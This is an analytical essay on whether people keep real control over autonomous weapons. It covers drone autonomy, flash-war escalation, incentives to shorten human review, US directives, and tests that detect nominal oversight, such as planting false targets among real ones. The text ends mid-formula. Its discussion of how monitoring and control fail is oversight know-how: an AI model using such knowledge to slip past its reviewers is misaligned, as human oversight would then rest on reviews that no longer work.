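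Long-range drones may already be closer to being autonomous weapons. Ukrainian officials say these drones switch from manual guidance to autonomous control for the final approach, when software analyses live video to identify military equipment. They are autonomous weapons during that approach if the software may strike any vehicle it identifies as military, rather than only one an operator has already chosen.

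Terminal guidance is spreading quickly. Trench Art reports that short-range drones received it on a large scale from 2025 and longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. It does not always work well. A pilot whose unit tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "raw, unfinished tech" and struggled with a vehicle moving over uneven ground. Poor tracking affects control as well as accuracy, because a drone that loses its lock on a tank may lock onto an ambulance behind it.

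Longer-range jamming gives militaries a reason to automate more of each flight. If the enemy's jammers reach 500 metres today and two kilometres next year, the pilot has to lock on from further away, when the target fills less of the picture and is harder to identify. The machine then flies more of the way on its own, and the pilot chooses the target with less information.

An army can instead protect the link. The same pilot expected drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which a jammer can't block, to become more common. Scharre notes that capable forces will have jam-resistant radio over short distances, so a person in a nearby vehicle could approve targets for drones flying ahead. He also finds it strange to cut a weapon's link to protect it from hackers. They could still put malicious software into it during maintenance, and its users would then have no way to regain control. Cables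 limit a drone's range, and nearby vehicles put the people inside in danger. Commanders under jamming will weigh these drawbacks against the price of a software update.

### Exchanges that neither side intended

Two autonomous weapons can start a battle that nobody ordered, even if each follows sensible rules. In a hypothetical case, two rival navies patrol a strait with uncrewed boats. The northern boats fire at any vessel that aims a fire-control radar at them, because this usually means a missile will follow. The southern boats aim their fire-control radar at any armed vessel that comes within five kilometres, to be ready if it attacks.

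1. A false navigation signal sends a northern boat 300 metres too far south.
2. A southern boat aims its radar.
3. The northern boat fires.
4. The other southern boats classify the launch as an attack and fire at every northern boat in range.

Each navy may have tested its boats thoroughly against its own idea of the other's, but neither could test them against the other's actual boats, because rivals keep their rules secret. Scharre adds that a drone creates a risk here that a Harpy does not. Launching a Harpy is already a decision to use force, but a government can send an armed drone on patrol during a crisis without intending to start a fight.

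Scharre's main evidence that machines can interact in this way comes from finance. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. American regulators found that a program had sold in 20 minutes what would normally take several hours to sell, and that high-speed trading programs reacted to it and to one another. Other researchers dispute that account. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with using his own algorithms to manipulate the market, so the crash may also have involved someone exploiting how other programs would respond. Stock exchanges now halt trading when prices fall too fast, and on one day in August 2015 they did so more than 1,000 times. Scharre argues that war has no equivalent body that can call a halt. He calls a conflict that escalates through such interactions between machines a "flash war".

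The comparison has limits. A trading program can send thousands of orders in a second at almost no cost, whereas a boat has a few missiles, which take a minute or more to arrive. Governments have also contained clashes between human crews. A flash war would need many armed machines close together with permission to fire, and leaders who could not or would not stop the fighting after the first exchange. The evidence better supports a warning about the first few minutes of a crisis than a forecast of an accidental war.

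A person can interrupt such a sequence by using knowledge that the rules leave out. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov had orders to report an attack, but he reported a malfunction because he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Petrov stopped the false alarm at the first step, but nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack, so the evidence does not show that he prevented a war.

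### Why each side shortens review

Petrov had minutes to decide, and competition tends to shorten that time. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre describes opponents who have to go faster to keep up with each other. A game between the two navies illustrates the incentive. Each navy chooses whether people will fully review its attacks or only glance at them. Higher numbers are better, and the northern navy's result comes first.

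| | South keeps full review | South shortens review |
|---|---|---|
| **North keeps full review** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **North shortens review** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If South keeps full review, North gets 4 by shortening its own review and 3 by keeping it in full. If South shortens review, North gets 2 by shortening and 1 by keeping full review. North therefore does better by shortening review whatever South does, and the same is true for South. Both end up with 2, although each would have got 3 if both had kept full review. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

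The result holds only if a navy gains more from the speed of a shorter review than it loses from the extra mistakes. Suppose each navy that shortens review loses two points for the friendly aircraft it shoots down and the fishermen it kills. Against a careful opponent, North now gets 2 by shortening review and 3 by keeping it in full. Against a hasty one, it gets 0 by shortening and 1 by keeping full review. Both navies would therefore keep full review without any agreement. In this table, the choice changes when the deduction for mistakes exceeds one point.

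Like Hill and Gerras's argument about speed, the assumption is more plausible for missile defence than for a planned strike on a building. Scharre also doubts it for weapons that target people, since soldiers on foot approach slowly enough for a defender to approve each shot. He thinks many other attacks could also be approved individually with little delay.

Commanders may nevertheless act as if it held everywhere, because they notice the harm from firing late sooner than the harm from hasty review. A ship's crew knows within a minute that it fired too late, while hasty review may lead to a strike on a wrong target that nobody investigates for months. The table also treats the choice as a single decision, but rivals who meet repeatedly could each keep review as long as the other did. Each would have to see what the other was doing, and A News notes that public information does not always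 establish how far people took part in a particular attack.

Time pressure reduces both the amount of review and its effectiveness. Scharre gives the example of chess teams that combine a person and a computer. In 2016 he considered them stronger than either alone, except in fast games with only 30 to 60 seconds per move, where the person added nothing and might do harm. Annett and Giordano say that forces are also tempted, when operations move quickly, to skip the continued evaluation that would show whether a system still works.

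### Normal accidents and disciplined crews

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. These systems are complex, so their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. He called such accidents "normal accidents".

His standard example, which Scharre retells, is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal shut down two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag for another system covered the light that would have shown this. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened and then stuck, and its indicator failed too. All this took 13 seconds. The operators, facing about 2,000 alarms, discovered the closed valve after eight minutes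 and the stuck one after two hours and 20 minutes.

Scharre thinks autonomous weapons have the same two properties and also face an enemy. Removing the person who approves each attack also removes a pause in which someone might notice a fault. He prefers designs such as C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. It automatically marks out areas around friendly aircraft where it must not fire, and a person still confirms each target. He concedes that people failed to prevent the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, but says they did stop the battery from firing at one friendly aircraft after another.

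Normal-accident theory rules out a guarantee against accidents, but it can't show that the risk is too high to accept. Any event with a chance above zero will probably happen given enough time, so a commander who is told that an accident is inevitable still doesn't know whether to expect it this week or in a thousand years. Whether the risk is acceptable depends on how often accidents happen and how many people they kill.

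High-reliability organisations run dangerous systems with few accidents. They defer to whoever has the relevant expertise, report small failures and practise constantly. Scharre's best military example of one is the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, which began after the loss of USS Thresher in 1963. The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. By 2003, when an admiral reported to Congress, it had lost one more, which the programme had not certified. Scharre doubts that many armed forces could apply such standards to all their autonomous weapons.

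The crews of Aegis warships are a closer comparison, since their system can fire automatically. A reader's notes on Scharre's later book, *Army of none*, describe Aegis as a well-managed system that SUBSAFE influenced. Its operators write and test the "doctrines" that set what the system does automatically, so they know its rules much as programmers know their own code. The crews have real control through these limits set in advance, but it depends on the radar, the data links and the crew's knowledge being as good in battle as in the tests.

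In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet hours after its strike group had first attacked the Houthis, who responded sooner than the crew expected. *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) reports that Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had failed for about three hours that evening. The ship had limited its own radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead was also having trouble. After the first report of the engagement, the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

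This run of unrelated faults resembles the accidents Perrow described. But the investigators called the incident entirely avoidable, and many of their findings concern lost discipline. The Gettysburg had operated with its strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days, according to The War Zone. An official said the group had trained together at sea for two days, with no time to repeat anything that did not work. In its own summary, the U.S. Navy blames a lack of joint training, cohesion and "forceful backup", the habit of challenging a colleague who is about to make a mistake. Both explanations can be right, because the Navy could have prevented each fault, but no commander could have promised to prevent every combination of them.

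*Machine Failing* argues that both theories start too late, because they examine how crews run a system after delivery. It cites a study of military aviation accidents in which 70 to 90% of safety-relevant decisions were made at the concept stage, usually before any operator had a say. The Gettysburg case partly supports this. Navy officials said that the fault in the ship's identification software affected ships across the fleet, and that they had since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis. Disciplined sailors could have reported the fault and allowed for it, but they couldn't have removed it.

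SUBSAFE's record covers only losses outside combat, so it can't show whether such discipline holds up in combat. The Red Sea is a better test, and its results are mixed. More than 30 American warships fought there, and the Houthis tried to attack naval forces more than 200 times, so one shootdown does not suggest that discipline collapsed throughout the fleet. But fighting took up time that careful crews need to repair equipment, train together and question what a screen shows. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the strike group. Various people knew about the degraded equipment and the missed training before that night, and he added that an accurate assessment would have prompted more questions and better support.

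## What governments require and what they have agreed

A government can require the kind of risk assessment that the Gettysburg's strike group lacked, and can specify what a weapon's users must know and be able to do. Official texts on autonomous weapons call for human judgement, control or involvement, but these words can impose strict requirements or very weak ones. A text requires effective control if it rules out weapons whose behaviour their users cannot change, but only a human presence if a trained person at a screen is enough to comply.

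### The American directive

The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023 as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Both versions require engineers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not require a person in the loop, and the 2023 text does not contain the phrase "in the loop". The weapon has to leave room for human judgement, but a commander can exercise that judgement when she chooses the weapon and sets its limits, without approving each target. Officials may approve weapons that attack with no further human input. Michael Horowitz, who co-authored the aircraft-identification experiments, ran the Pentagon office for emerging capabilities when the revision came out. He told reporters that the directive "does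 not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

The Arms Control Association pointed out that neither version of the directive explains how much judgement is appropriate. Tan cites a 2016 American statement to the United Nations which described the vagueness as deliberate, because the right level depends on where forces use the weapon. That is a fair reason for not fixing one level for every weapon. A captain whose ship is alone on the open sea can safely leave more to an automatic gun than a commander whose munition is searching farmland. But the directive also sets no minimum, so it is hard to show that any particular weapon falls short.

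Other clauses in the directive are more specific. The table sets them against the four conditions for effective control.

| Condition | What the directive requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Attacks must stay within a time, an area and other limits that match the intentions of the commander and operator | Whether anyone has formed an intent about the particular object that the weapon strikes |
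| Knowledge | Trained operators must be able to understand the display, and their training must cover the weapon's limitations | What they must know about the place and the people in it, which is a matter for the law of war |
| Power | Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and there must be a way to deactivate an AI system that behaves in unintended ways | Whether a person must be able to stop a weapon that is working as designed |
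| Time | If a weapon is operator-supervised, people must be able to end an attack before "unacceptable levels of damage occur" | How many seconds that gives them, and when a weapon needs a supervisor at all |

The clause on intentions comes closest to requiring effective control. Under it, a weapon that cannot keep to its limits must end the attack or request further input from the operator. The loitering munition that destroys itself on leaving its ten-kilometre square would comply. But the limits reflect what the commander wanted at launch, so the munition would still comply if it destroyed a launcher after a ceasefire.

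The directive also requires users to act with "appropriate care" and obey the law of war. An officer who approves every target without reading her screen would probably breach that requirement. Her weapon would still comply with the directive, because it allows her to exercise judgement even though she doesn't.

### Reviews, tests and exemptions

In the United States, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The same officials review the weapon again before forces receive it, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering.

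At the first review, the officials check that the design leaves room for human judgement, keeps attacks within the intended limits and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also need a plan for testing and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they must verify that:

- testers have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including possible enemy action;
- training and displays have been shown to let people exercise judgement;
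- engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior;
- someone will watch for changes in the surroundings, the data or the way forces use the weapon that could cause failures;
- lawyers have completed their review.

The weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Software changes after the first operational tests also require new testing. These rules address the problem that passing earlier tests is weak evidence of how a weapon will perform after engineers retrain it.

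The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never firing. An approved weapon may therefore still hit the wrong target. Some such standard is unavoidable, because no realistic number of tests could prove that a weapon never fails. But the directive gives no figure for an acceptable level, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the standard is.

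Several kinds of weapon need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against objects, when attacks come too fast or in too great a number;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against objects;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some jammers.

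A new weapon that did the same job as Phalanx or Patriot would therefore usually be exempt from the senior review, although some of the best-documented failures of human supervision have involved such weapons. It would still need ordinary testing and a legal review. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for other weapons in cases of urgent military need.

The first exemption depends on whether an operator has selected a "specific target group". Tan imagines a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones search for them one by one, they may attack tanks that were never in the formation. The directive does not make clear whether the operator has still selected those targets, and so whether the swarm needed senior review as an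 autonomous weapon.

The directive does not cover mines, cyber operations or systems that are not weapons. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic notes that it also does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. Otherwise, officials could review a missile twice without ever applying the same review to the software that chose its target.

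### Whether officials carry out the rules

The directive requires AI in weapons to comply with the Pentagon's strategy for responsible AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in October that 29 of the strategy's 64 tasks were still unfinished in April 2026. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), the division responsible had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, and the council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

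The auditors also surveyed officials working on ten AI projects, some of them weapons. Four said the requirements for their projects were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the systems continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to establish how common these problems are, and some were at an early stage. The principles come from a memo, not a binding instruction. Still, if an official does not know whether anyone will monitor a system, the promise of monitoring is weak evidence that people will notice when it goes wrong.

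Pressure to approve equipment quickly can also weaken a review. A Pentagon memorandum on counter-drone weapons instructs approval authorities to treat delay as an operational risk and calls for legal reviews generally within ten days of receiving the necessary information. Officials who deny a request to use such a weapon must record their reasons and send them to a task force, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. This requirement makes refusal more work, although the memorandum does not authorise anyone to compromise safety, and a base under drone attack does need its defences soon.

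### New orders from Washington

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought this could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. It is not clear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, which was due by 3 September, or what it would require of commanders. The department revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it publicly, so the lack of an announcement would not prove that it missed the deadline.

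The White House memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that it must be possible to monitor their operation and effects and to "take corrective action as needed". This covers part of effective control, since people cannot correct a machine without some power over it. But the definition does not specify who must have this ability, or whether they must be able to act before harm occurs. An army that watched its munition destroy a farm lorry and then retrained the classifier could claim to have monitored the outcome and taken corrective action.

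The April targeting doctrine includes a new chapter on the future of targeting, which says the speed of war and the advances of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them. Commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing whatever tools they use.

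In reply, a Pentagon official said that the department's AI "technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This does not contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing present systems and the chapter concerns future ones. It also does not establish how much commanders know about each target. A commander remains responsible even if she has only seconds to decide, so a promise to keep commanders responsible does not guarantee that they will have effective control.

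On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. He argued that the pace of war was changing faster than the process to support it, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's first operational capability. The mission statement quoted there is about building cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers. It does not mention human judgement, although Directive 3000.09 would apply to the command as it does to the rest of the department.

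The command still needs authorisation from Congress. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes support for it in the annual defence bill as uncertain. The memo proposes that, if Congress does not act, Hegseth delegate the powers he already has.

### Who holds control when a company supplies the software

Anthropic, an American AI company, supplied its models to the Pentagon's classified networks, and the military used them in operations against Iran. The contract barred their use for lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted the models for "all lawful purposes". When Anthropic refused to drop the limits, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen,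 a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, describes two questions behind the dispute: who controls a system after deployment, and what its user may lawfully do with it.

NSPM-11 settles the first question in the government's favour. Agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that military forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they may grant exceptions of up to a year.

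A supplier could affect a commander's control in several ways, for example if it provides the planning software that recommends when to strike a rocket launcher.

- A contract may forbid the army to connect the software to a weapon that selects its own targets. The company then limits what the army may do, but has no influence over any particular strike.
- The company may be able to switch the software off remotely. The commander then has the software's help only for as long as the company allows it.
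- The company may change the model without telling her. She can still give it orders, but her tests no longer show how it will respond.

The ban on disabling or secretly modifying systems protects the commander in the last two cases by preventing an outsider from taking away her power or making her knowledge out of date. But removing the company's switch does not help her control software that is too fast for her to stop or too complex for her to predict.

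Contract limits raise a different problem, because they let a company restrict how armed forces use its technology. According to NDTV, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons", and the company held that people should make the final decision to use force. Developers may know more than their customers about how a model fails, so armed forces have reason to take such a warning seriously. But voters cannot remove a company's executives, who could change or abandon its limits at any time. The Pentagon can fairly object that a private supplier should not decide how a country defends itself.

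Directive 3000.09 allows officials to approve autonomous weapons, so limiting use to "all lawful purposes" would not have resolved the disagreement, which was about whether there should be a limit beyond existing law and policy. Nguyen wants Congress to write the revised rules on autonomous weapons into legislation, which would at least leave the decision to elected lawmakers. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

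### British, Chinese and Russian positions

In a 2022 policy on military AI, Britain's Ministry of Defence said that weapons which identify, select and attack targets need "context-appropriate human involvement". People could provide this by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting limits in advance. Like the American directive, the policy lets people exercise judgement before launch and does not set a minimum level of involvement.

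In a paper for the Geneva talks the same year, China proposed banning only the weapons it called unacceptable. The paper listed five features of such weapons: they are lethal, they carry out their whole task without human control, nobody can stop them once they have started, they kill indiscriminately, and they can learn in ways that exceed people's expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, a working abort command would be enough to exempt it, even if the crew never had time to use it. Few armies would want a weapon that met the full description, so China could support this ban and give up very little.

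Russia has argued in its papers for the talks that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. It accepts that people can keep control by limiting a weapon's targets, area and period of operation. Those limits can be effective, but a state that chooses its own methods also judges for itself whether they work.

### What the Geneva talks have agreed

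The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision that many others support. Drafts that the expert group discussed in 2024 and 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combined "judgement", the American term, with "control", the term campaigners prefer, but did not specify how much of either a given attack requires.

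On 4 September 2026 the group agreed on a report that contains what Human Rights Watch (2026) calls "elements for an instrument". According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), the agreement included basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons. The group did not decide whether the instrument should be legally binding.

In October, a UN General Assembly committee approved a resolution, supported by 163 states, calling for negotiations on an instrument. Such resolutions do not bind governments, and this one did not oblige the Geneva conference to act. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

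The treaty's members then held their five-yearly Review Conference, which ended early on 21 November. They instructed the experts to spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 the experts are to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol. A News reports that major powers, reportedly including the United States and Russia, had opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

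Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, according to Anews. Both descriptions are reasonable, because after more than ten years of discussion governments have agreed to draft a text, but any of them can still prevent it from becoming law.

### The case for binding rules

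The ICRC wants a treaty to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict all others. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, would also ban weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. These proposals go further than the American directive because they would make some weapons illegal no matter how carefully officials reviewed them.

Supporters of a treaty argue that humanitarian law forbids certain results, such as attacks on civilians, but does not settle how much a person must know before releasing a weapon that chooses its own target. Armies can disagree about how many strikes one decision may cover. A treaty could set common limits on area, duration and types of target, which would let governments object to a weapon before it killed anyone.

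Supporters, including Human Rights Watch and its allies, also warn that these weapons could become entrenched in military practice before governments agree on rules. An army that has bought thousands of autonomous drones and trained its soldiers to rely on them will find a ban harder to accept than one that has not. The UN human rights office adds that unless states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, armed groups and criminals could obtain them more easily.

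A Russian drone strike that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 shows what such rules might and might not add. Outlook India, citing a New York Times investigation, reports that investigators who examined the wreckage found a small Nvidia computer and software that appeared to use visual recognition. The operators had apparently directed the drone to the station, and the software then selected a particular object there, probably propane tanks.

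The operators chose the place, and if the station was a civilian object, existing law already forbade the attack without a treaty on autonomy. If they had instead sent the same drone over a town to look for fuel tanks, they would not have known which station it would strike or who would be there. Limits on area and target type would address that risk before launch, whereas a prosecutor would have to show afterwards what the operators knew.

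### The case against binding rules

Governments that oppose a treaty argue that existing humanitarian law is adequate because it already binds commanders, whatever weapon they use. On this view, an army that releases a weapon it cannot predict is already breaking the law, and new rules might suggest that the old ones did not cover such cases.

The argument is right about the duties, but states interpret them for themselves, usually in secret, and may disagree about how much foresight a lawful attack requires. A treaty would help only if its wording were more exact. A binding protocol that required "appropriate" human judgement would leave much the same gaps as the American directive. A voluntary text with firm limits on area and duration could protect more people if armies followed it.

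Another objection is that a treaty would bind only the states that joined, and the most powerful might stay out. This happened with the Ottawa Treaty on anti-personnel mines, which governments negotiated outside the Geneva convention, where consensus had produced weaker rules. Most countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not, and several of Russia's neighbours have since decided to leave. A country that expects to fight a non-member may fear that, if only one side keeps the limits, it will be slower than its enemy or run out of soldiers sooner.

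That fear is more justified for missile defence, where approval can take too long, than for attacks on soldiers on foot. Most of the leading proposals would not ban all autonomous defences, because they focus on weapons that are unpredictable or that target people.

Stop Killer Robots has identified the General Assembly as another place to start negotiations if the Geneva talks fail. No single government could block a treaty there, and more than 95 countries supported a treaty during the Review Conference, according to a count by the coalition reported by A News. But the countries whose armies have the most autonomous weapons might not join a treaty negotiated in the General Assembly. Those countries take part in the Geneva talks, but they may agree only to wording loose enough to allow the weapons they already plan to build.

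## How real control could be told from nominal control, and whether reliability could replace it

A treaty that requires human control will protect people only if inspectors can tell whether an armed force has it. Inspectors can test an abort command in a hangar. They also have to test people at work, because whether an officer would notice a bus on her screen depends on the officer, the display and how many targets are waiting for her review.

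States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must already review the legality of each new weapon. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) proposes adding questions about human control to these reviews. Reviewers of the munition that hunts rocket launchers would ask:

- what else fits its target profile, including people, and how testers checked this;
- whether the commander can limit its area and flight time tightly enough to judge the strikes it might make;
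- what it can report back to her, and whether that is enough for her to decide if it should continue;
- whether she can switch it off or change its settings after launch;
- who answers for its technical performance, in addition to the commander.

The answers affect one another, since a weapon with a broad target profile may need a smaller area and a shorter flight. The paper would also require a new review if engineers changed the software, or if an army connected a remotely piloted drone to a computer that told it what to strike. It does not define how much control is enough. It argues for a new legal duty of human control, because reviewers can only test a weapon against existing law.

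These questions, like Article 36's earlier list, mostly concern what a weapon and its procedures allow people to do, so they would not identify the careless officer.

### Testing the people who use the weapon

Decision time is the easiest thing to measure. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a file that takes ten minutes to read can't have read it, so a very short time can show that her control is nominal. A long time proves less, because she may not have spent it on the file. A short time can also be compatible with real control, for example if she had already watched the target for three days.

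*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about software that AI systems write and test, suggests comparing the median review time with the time available and tracking the length of the queue. Queue length is useful because a median can hide rushed reviews. An officer who spends 15 minutes on each of 60 files and five seconds on each of another 40 has a median of 15 minutes.

Rejections are more informative if inspectors know how often the machine is wrong. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, someone who never overrides a fallible machine "is not reviewing". That inference is fair only after enough decisions. If 1% of proposals are wrong, a run of 50 has a 61% chance of containing no errors, so an officer who approved all 50 may have been careful. For a run of 500, the chance is only 0.7%.

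A high rejection rate can mislead too, because an officer could reject every tenth target without reading any of them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal-detection task, in which people look for cues that something is wrong. Performance depends on both the share of wrong targets that the officer rejects and the share of valid ones. The careful reviewer in the earlier example rejected 70% of wrong targets and 5% of valid ones. An officer who rejected every tenth target unread would reject about 10% of each.

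*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) made this kind of comparison among workers who screened calls to a child-welfare hotline using software that sometimes showed the wrong risk score. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the workers accepted almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. They were using other information to correct the software's errors. The researchers could make the comparison because they knew the correct scores, whereas an army may never learn who was in a building it bombed.

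Planting false targets among real ones solves this problem, because the testers know the right answer. They might give an officer 20 proposals in which a school or a lorry full of pipes is labelled a launcher. If she catches 14, her catch rate is 70%, though with so few cases her true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%. The testers can also have her identify targets without the software, to check that she can do the work at all.

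She may learn to recognise the fakes, perhaps because their images are older than the rest, or she may become more careful only because she expects them. The testers can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of. If they had used the same records as the planners in the Minab case, they would have counted the school as a valid target. Someone could also attack a false target, so engineers would have to block such targets from reaching a weapon.

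The results also depend on what happens to officers who reject targets. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases where the machine is known to be wrong and making sure that overriding it does not harm their careers. An officer may catch every planted error in an exercise and still approve doubtful targets in a war if her commander judges her by how many she processes.

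A crew that catches a false target may still be unable to stop the attack, so a force also needs drills in which the crew have to use the stop command. The clock should start when the instructor, without warning the crew, feeds a false target into the system. If it starts when the instructor shouts "stop", and the gun falls silent two seconds later, the drill has measured only the last step. The supervisor who needed 18 seconds in all spent 16 of them noticing the target, understanding it and deciding what to do.

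Drills should include a jammed radio link and a superior who is hard to reach. They can also test control more directly by changing the commander's goal. Halfway through an exercise, she could decide to capture a launcher intact instead of destroying it, and the testers would see whether the strike still went ahead. A good result applies only to similar conditions, and even 20 successes in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 14%.

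After a real attack, investigators need logs. An essay for the Hoover Institution compares such inquiries with air crash investigations, which establish whether the user or the equipment failed and then who was responsible for the training or the faulty part. A useful log would record what the officer's screen displayed, which files she opened, what messages reached her and when she gave each order. It could show that a report of children at the site never arrived, which would point to the people who ran the system for sharing intelligence. But a log can't show what she noticed. Even if an image of a playground was on her screen for 30 seconds, she may not have looked at it. The armed force keeps the logs itself, so outsiders have to trust that nobody has changed them.

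### Tests that armed forces are known to use

The US Department of Defense requires several tests with operators. *DoDI 5000.89* (2020) calls for actual operators to work through complete scenarios during development, so that testers can collect data on how people use the displays. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers later tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, adds measures of how often a system performs its tasks correctly, how often it does something unintended, and how quickly it responds to its users. It also calls for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators.

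Measuring the combined accuracy of the software and its operator can't reveal whether the operator is passive. If the software is right 99% of the time and the operator approves everything, the two together are also right 99% of the time. To detect a passive operator, testers would have to compare the pair's accuracy with that of the software alone, or give the operator proposals that the testers know are wrong.

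The manual does not yet apply to generative AI, so it would not cover a language-model planner. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) leaves out decision aids that do not physically act, although control can most easily become a formality when a person approves a machine's proposals. The guidebook acknowledges that the Pentagon's measures of how people and autonomous systems work together are "not yet comprehensive or mature". The department's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) includes "calibrated trust" among the things to test, meaning that people should rely on a machine only as far as its performance warrants.

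These documents set out what testers should do, but there is much less public evidence of what they have found. The errors Hawley reported in 2017 among Patriot crews suggest that at least some Army tests include surprises. It is not publicly known whether any armed force plants false targets in a working approval queue, or how many its officers catch.

### Turning control into a single score

Inspectors who have several test results may want to combine them into one number. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, proposed a way to do this for cyber weapons that choose their own targets and act without approval for each attack. They rate a system from 0 to 1 on five features and add the ratings with fixed weights:

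control = 0.25 × understanding + 0.25 × prediction + 0.30 × override + 0.10 × time + 0.10 × audit

Understanding and prediction refer to how well the state using the weapon knows how the weapon behaves and can list its targets in advance. Override is the power to abort. Time is how long people have to reverse an action once they can see it. Audit depends on whether someone outside the unit can review complete logs.

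A weapon could get full marks for everything except time. Its abort command would always work, but its users would see each action only when it was too late to reverse. It would score 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.30 + 0 + 0.10 = 0.90, even though nobody could use the abort command to prevent harm.

The pass mark depends on the target:

pass mark = 0.70 × p + 0.30 × (1 − 1/R)

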